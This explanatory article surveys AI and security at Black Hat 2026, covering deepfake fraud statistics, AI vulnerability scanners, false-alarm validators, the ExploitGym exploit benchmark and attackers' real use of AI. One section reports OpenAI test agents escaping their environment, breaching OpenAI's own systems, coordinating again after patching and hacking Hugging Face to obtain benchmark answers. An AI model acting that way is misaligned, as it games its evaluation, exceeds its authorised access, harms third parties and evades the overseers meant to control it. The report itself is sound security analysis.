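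There is less evidence from real attacks. The security company Group-IB said in 2025 that live deepfake calls by criminals remained "limited", according to *Here's how deepfake vishing attacks work*. In TechNewsWorld's *Researchers Mount Vishing Attacks With Real-Time Voice Cloning*, Alex Quilici, who runs the call-management company YouMail, said that faked calls from chief executives were "certainly not widespread", but that text messages impersonating them were. Texts are easier to send and seem to work. In 2026, Google Cloud reported that attackers were using executives' cloned voices in calls to company help desks. It also put vishing at 23% of cloud-related security incidents, but that figure includes calls in ordinary human voices.

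### Fraud figures and the 2026 programme

Forrester analysts saw little of deepfakes at Black Hat in August 2026. They thought that human risk in general "barely registered" there, and called the conference "a code event through and through". This was their impression as attendees, not a count of talks, but it fits the programme's shift towards software flaws.

Official figures don't show an enormous wave of deepfake fraud that the speakers were ignoring. In 2025, the FBI counted AI-related complaints in its annual report for the first time. It recorded 22,364 complaints with losses of $893 million, or 2.2% of all complaints and 4.3% of all losses. These figures can include complaints that don't involve deepfakes.

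Investment fraud made up $632 million of the AI-related losses, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. Losses were much smaller in the categories closest to the attacks shown at Black Hat. iTnews reports just over $30 million for AI-related business email compromise, about 1% of all losses from that type of fraud, and just over $5 million for scams that use a cloned voice to impersonate a relative in distress. The Arup fraudsters took nearly as much in one theft as American victims of AI-related business email compromise reported losing in a year.

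As the FBI warned, these totals could be well short of the truth, because victims of a good clone may never learn that they heard one. Other victims may wrongly blame AI for a talented human impersonator. The FBI's count also covers only one year, so it can't show whether the problem is growing.

Hong Kong has counted deepfake fraud separately since 2023. In 2024, a legislator cited a study that reportedly found a tenfold rise in deepfake scams there within a year. The police had recorded three cases in total, including the HK$200 million Arup fraud. They recorded none among 11,565 technology crimes from January to May 2026, according to the Hong Kong Legislative Council's *Work Related to Safeguarding Information Security* (2026). Police can only count the deepfakes they recognise, so the true number may not be zero.

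Criminals still make plenty of money by impersonating people, though they don't seem to need a cloned voice or face for most of it. In 2025, business email compromise cost Americans $3 billion, and impersonation of government officials cost them nearly $800 million.

A shortage of new results is a better explanation for why the programme had so little on deepfakes. By 2026, cloning a voice was no longer new. The remedies Canham proposed in 2021 are still sensible, but they are office procedures and give a researcher little to demonstrate. Live video and how often clones fool people would still have been good subjects. Fashion probably mattered too, since AI that finds software flaws was giving researchers plenty of new material. The rejected submissions would show whether researchers had stopped proposing deepfake talks or the review board had stopped choosing them.

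## AI that finds and exploits software flaws

By 2026, speakers at Black Hat talked much more about software flaws than about cloned voices and faces. Attacks on software also have clearer results than attacks on people, because an exploit either works on a test machine or fails.

### How an AI bug-finder works

Before LLMs, the main automated method for finding flaws was *fuzzing*, which feeds a program huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs and checks for crashes. A fuzzer has no information about what the program is meant to do, so it tends to miss flaws that don't cause a crash, such as one that shows a customer another customer's records.

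An AI bug-finder can start by reading the code and proposing places where it may be flawed. The harness gives the model a running copy of the program to test each one, and a validator then checks whether the flaw is real. *The AIpocalypse or how LLM-based exploitation is the new normal* describes a four-stage version whose last stage tries to turn a crash into an exploit. The earlier stages do work that used to need separate tools, including fuzzers.

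NOVA, a system built by Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, finds software flaws and drafts a fix for each. In two months it confirmed 14,090 flaws in 3,915 open-source projects, according to Virtualization Review's *Black Hat USA 2026 Research Roundup* (2026). Unit 42 rated 39.7% of them high or critical, and said 92% were errors of logic or meaning that fuzzing has trouble finding.

### False alarms

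A model can also write a confident, detailed report of a flaw that doesn't exist. In a 2025 briefing, summarised in Conference Intel's *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, the computer scientist Brendan Dolan-Gavitt argued that carelessly built agents raise an overwhelming number of false alarms, and that large scans make this much worse because of the *base-rate fallacy*. This is the mistake of judging an alarm by the test's accuracy while ignoring how rare real flaws are.

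Suppose one target in 1,000 has a flaw, and a test catches 99% of flawed targets but wrongly flags 1% of sound ones. Among 100,000 targets, 100 have a flaw and the test flags 99 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 sound ones. The share of alarms that are real is

99 / (99 + 999) ≈ 9%

Someone therefore has to throw out about ten reports for each one they keep. A more sensitive test would hardly help, since catching all 100 flaws would raise the share of alarms that are real to only 9.1%. For that share to reach 90%, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.011%.

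Dolan-Gavitt's remedy was to give the final decision to a *deterministic* validator instead of the model. The validator is an ordinary program that always gives the same answer on the same evidence. One kind uses a canary, a secret value planted where only a successful attack could reach it. The agent must return the value to show that the attack worked; otherwise the harness drops the finding, however persuasive the agent's report. Conference Intel credits the work with more than 650 confirmed flaws.

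However, a validator also discards real flaws it cannot confirm. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (December 2026) notes that logic bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. Logic bugs seem to make up much of NOVA's total. Unit 42 says NOVA tests its proofs of concept in clean environments, but confirming a logic bug also requires deciding what the software was supposed to do.

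People who receive the reports can independently check them. *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026) describes 372 reports from Anthropic's scanner about radare2, a program of over a million lines that pancake maintains mostly alone. Pancake tested every report, found no false alarms, and gave much of the credit to the harness, which had reproduced each crash. By a common rule of thumb (3/n), zero in 372 means the true share of false reports is probably below about 0.8%. This was only one program, but it had already been through years of fuzzing and an earlier round of AI scanning.

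### Weston's keynote

On 5 August 2026, David Weston, Microsoft's corporate vice president for AI security, gave a keynote called *The End of Rare: Defending When Offense Is Cheap*. Companies rely on barriers inside their systems, such as those separating one cloud customer from another. Weston argued that these barriers have held because flaws in them were scarce and expensive to find, so most attackers used phishing or stolen passwords instead. "It's no longer rare," he told SiliconANGLE in *Microsoft looks beyond faster patching to safer software in the AI era* (2026).

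Weston said Microsoft was handling about nine times as many vulnerabilities a month as in March. According to CIO Dive, the number was doubling every six weeks. The two figures are consistent, since a ninefold rise at that pace takes 19 weeks. "We don't know if this curve is going to hold true," Weston cautioned, according to IANS's *MSFT Agentic Security Lead Says AI Is Making Critical Vulnerabilities Less Rare* (2026).

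The figure counts flaws that Microsoft processes and patches, not attacks. Microsoft runs AI scanners on its own products, so some of the rise comes from defenders looking harder. Attackers could have found the same flaws, but once customers install the patches, attackers have fewer flaws to use.

Weston also reported a test on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Microsoft's harness, MDASH, had found more than 200 flaws in the company's own version of Linux. An added module automatically produced proofs of concept for 182 of them, or about 91%. *Working Exploits Now Cost $3.61. Reactive Defense Can't Survive That* (Black Kite, 2026) gives the average cost as $3.61 and the average time as 21.5 minutes. Black Kite, a security vendor that attended the talk, is the only source for these two numbers. Its headline also calls the proofs of concept "working exploits". According to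 CIO Dive, Weston said many of them were, but the article gives no number.

Plaskett (2026) writes in *Postcards From Las Vegas* that the keynote matched his own view of the field. His team at NCC Group also uses agents to find and exploit flaws. His account somewhat supports the general picture, but it doesn't confirm the numbers.

### Why 91% and 17% differ

Weston also cited ExploitGym, a benchmark on which AI produced working exploits for 157 of 898 real vulnerabilities, or 17%. The two results measure different stages of an attack, so they don't conflict.

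| | Microsoft's test | ExploitGym |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A flaw found by scanning code | An input that already triggers the flaw |
| Goal | A proof of concept | An exploit that runs unauthorised code |
| Flaws | About 200, all in the Linux kernel | 898, of which 193 are in the Linux kernel |
| Result | 182 (91%) | 157 (17%) |

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) starts roughly where Microsoft's test ended. It gave each agent a proof of concept and two hours to gain control of the program with it. As with the canary, the agent had to retrieve a secret that it could reach only by running unauthorised code. A second AI then judged whether the agent had used the intended flaw.

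The best model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, retrieved the secret 226 times, but in 69 cases it used a different flaw, so those don't count towards the 157. An attacker wouldn't care which flaw worked, so 25% (226 of 898) is arguably the more relevant figure.

The kernel flaws are the closest match to Microsoft's. Mythos Preview exploited only 12 of these 193 flaws (6%), while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 exploited 22 (11%). Wang and colleagues switched off standard defences for these runs. With the defences back on, 45 of Mythos Preview's 157 exploits still worked, including three of the 12 in the kernel.

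Other features of the benchmark lower the score. Each agent got one attempt, and Mythos Preview was still finding new exploits when the researchers extended the limit to six hours. Some of the 898 flaws may be impossible to exploit. The results date from May 2026, and both companies have since released newer models, so 17% is probably too low for the best models now.

GPT-5.5's runs, including failed ones, cost $34.55 on average, so 898 runs cost about $31,000, or about $259 for each of the 120 working exploits. That is some 70 times the reported price of a proof of concept, and the exploit may fail against a machine with normal defences. Even so, $259 is far less than weeks of an expert's time would cost.

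### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

At the same event, Eric Wallace and Michael Dalton of OpenAI described how agents running on an experimental OpenAI model had escaped from their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though nobody had told them to. Fortune (2026) reports that the agents were looking for the answers to ExploitGym, which Wallace had helped to write. They got in on 11 July and reached the production database that held the solutions, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

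OpenAI was slow to notice what its agents were doing. They had been exploiting flaws in the company's own systems since May, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). An outage in early July, rather than a security alert, led OpenAI to investigate. The company patched the flaw and resumed training, but two days later the agents were coordinating again by another route. OpenAI learned of its part in the Hugging Face breach only when it contacted Hugging Face about exposed credentials. Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

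According to Mastercard, Dalton concluded that "AI-orchestrated, fully automated offensive attacks are real now." The incident supports him because nobody staged it, the victim was a real company with working defences, and no person directed the agents' steps. Before this, a sceptic could say that AI attacks worked only on targets a speaker had picked.

The OpenAI-Hugging Face breach is weaker evidence about criminals. OpenAI doesn't intend to release the model and had reduced the model's guardrails for the test. The agents worked together for weeks on OpenAI's computers. Neither Axios nor IANS's *Inside the OpenAI-Hugging Face Breach* (2026) gives the cost or the number of failed attempts, so it is unclear whether such an attack would be profitable. Unlike criminals, the agents also didn't have to make money from the break-in or avoid arrest.

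Some of these differences may not last. OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing* warns that agents can already run long operations on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. Dalton expects criminals to copy the agents' teamwork "in the near future". OpenAI sells AI for defence, so it has a commercial interest in this forecast, though it is unlikely to have chosen this incident as advertising. In *The Defender’s Window*, Brockman concedes that OpenAI had underestimated what its models could do in the real world.

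### Herbert-Voss's case for calm

Ari Herbert-Voss had taken a less alarming view in April, in a keynote at Black Hat Asia. He once led red-team work on OpenAI's models, according to Black Hat, and now runs RunSybil, which sells automated attack testing. He compared AI with fuzzing, which also uncovered a large number of bugs in the 2000s and left people to work out which ones mattered. He expected AI to strengthen defences in the end, and said security experts would still have plenty to do.

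He also said that several open models working together could match Anthropic's Mythos at finding flaws, because each model catches things the others miss. A later test by the security company Echo, reported in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026), supports that reasoning. Echo ran three models on the same code with the same harness, and 121 potential flaws remained after checks. Only one was found by all three models, and 100 were found by just one model. Each model found about 48 on average, so relying on a single model would miss many.

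A good harness can also make up for a weaker model. Security researcher Niels Provos built one that found new zero-days with older commercial models and with the open-weight GLM-5.1, according to APNIC (2026).

Herbert-Voss's claim holds up better for finding flaws than for exploiting them. On ExploitGym, GLM-5.1 produced four working exploits, while Mythos Preview produced 157. Several open models together could produce more than four, but combining them would help little if they all fail at the same hard step.

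Reports disagree on how he rated Mythos on complex flaws. DigitalToday, relaying The Register, says he rated it as strong on everything from easy bugs to complex ones. A daily.dev summary of Dark Reading's report says he saw major gains only on shallow, low-severity bugs. Both could be accurate if he meant that Mythos finds complex flaws but isn't much better at it than earlier models. Neither version is a transcript, so his view on this point is uncertain.

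Other experts are divided on Mythos. The security technologist Bruce Schneier argued that it isn't clearly better than other LLMs at finding bugs, according to the Berkman Klein Center (2026). Cloudflare, which ran Mythos on more than fifty of its own code repositories, called it "a real step forward".

His claim that experts are still needed is well supported, though their share of the work is shrinking. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used software project curl, told Gizmodo that LLMs find bugs very well but are "not super good" at judging how serious the bugs are. But PentesterLab (2026) reports that an OpenAI model set up a fuzzing laboratory in a day, and that such models can now do some of the crash sorting that takes up much of an expert's time.

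Defenders also need experts more than attackers do. A software maker has to assess every report in case it is serious, whereas an attacker needs only one exploitable flaw and can discard the remaining reports unread.

### What real attackers did in 2026

Company studies released around Black Hat in August mostly found that AI was speeding up familiar attacks. In one case reported by Unit 42, a Chinese-speaking attacker used AI to look for seven known types of weakness but did the exploitation by hand. The campaign didn't fully compromise its intended targets, and OpenAI disabled a linked account. Virtualization Review also describes a study by Cisco Talos, a security research group, of attackers' records from AI coding tools. Less experienced attackers got limited but working results, while advanced ones built more elaborate systems.

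Talos found that attackers got in through phishing in more than half of the break-ins it handled in the second quarter of 2026, up from about a third in the first. Black Kite's impression from the conference was the opposite, that phishing was becoming less common relative to direct attacks on internet-facing devices. Talos's figure is the better guide because Talos counted its own cases, while Black Kite was describing a few groups of attackers from the talks. However, Talos's clients may not be typical.

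Attackers in the August studies used AI to write software, scout targets, generate malicious code and run larger operations. To get in, they still relied on phishing, stolen credentials, exposed services, misconfigured systems and software their targets trusted. According to Virtualization Review, AI had not replaced the attack paths defenders already knew.

The evidence for fully automated attacks by criminals is much weaker. Black Kite mentions research on a ransomware operation that found targets, attacked them and corrected its own mistakes without human help, but does not say how many victims it had.

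### Whether the two sides disagree

Weston said in the same keynote that most break-ins start with phishing, other trickery or stolen credentials, and that when attackers do exploit a flaw, it is usually a known one. He said attackers use only about 90 of the tens of thousands of documented vulnerabilities in real attacks each year. TrustedSec, a security consultancy that objects to the alarm over Mythos, describes present-day attacks similarly.

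Weston mainly predicts what attackers will be able to afford, while Talos and the other August studies describe what attackers have done so far. A cheap exploit doesn't help a criminal who already gets in with a stolen password, but it could become attractive if companies got better at stopping phishing or if the target were valuable enough.

Faster attacks on known flaws would fit both Weston's warning and the August studies, because the way in would be familiar. CrowdStrike, another security company, saw attackers linked to China exploit vulnerabilities within 24 hours of a good proof of concept becoming available. Dataminr, which monitors threats, put the median time to install a patch at 43 days, up from 32. If AI can produce a proof of concept in minutes, attackers could exploit more known flaws before they are patched.

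Dalton and Herbert-Voss disagree about how long attacks will need people. Dalton thinks agents can already carry out whole attacks, while Herbert-Voss thought they still needed experts. The Hugging Face breach, which came after Herbert-Voss's talk, is evidence against the strongest version of his view, at least for a frontier model with a laboratory's resources. The evidence from criminals, such as the attacker who automated the scouting but not the exploitation, still fits his view fairly well.

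Weston's figure of 90 is a way to test his prediction. If cheap exploits are changing what attackers do, the number should rise well above 90 in the next few years. The measure is imperfect because it counts distinct flaws rather than victims, and attackers can use one flaw against thousands of companies.
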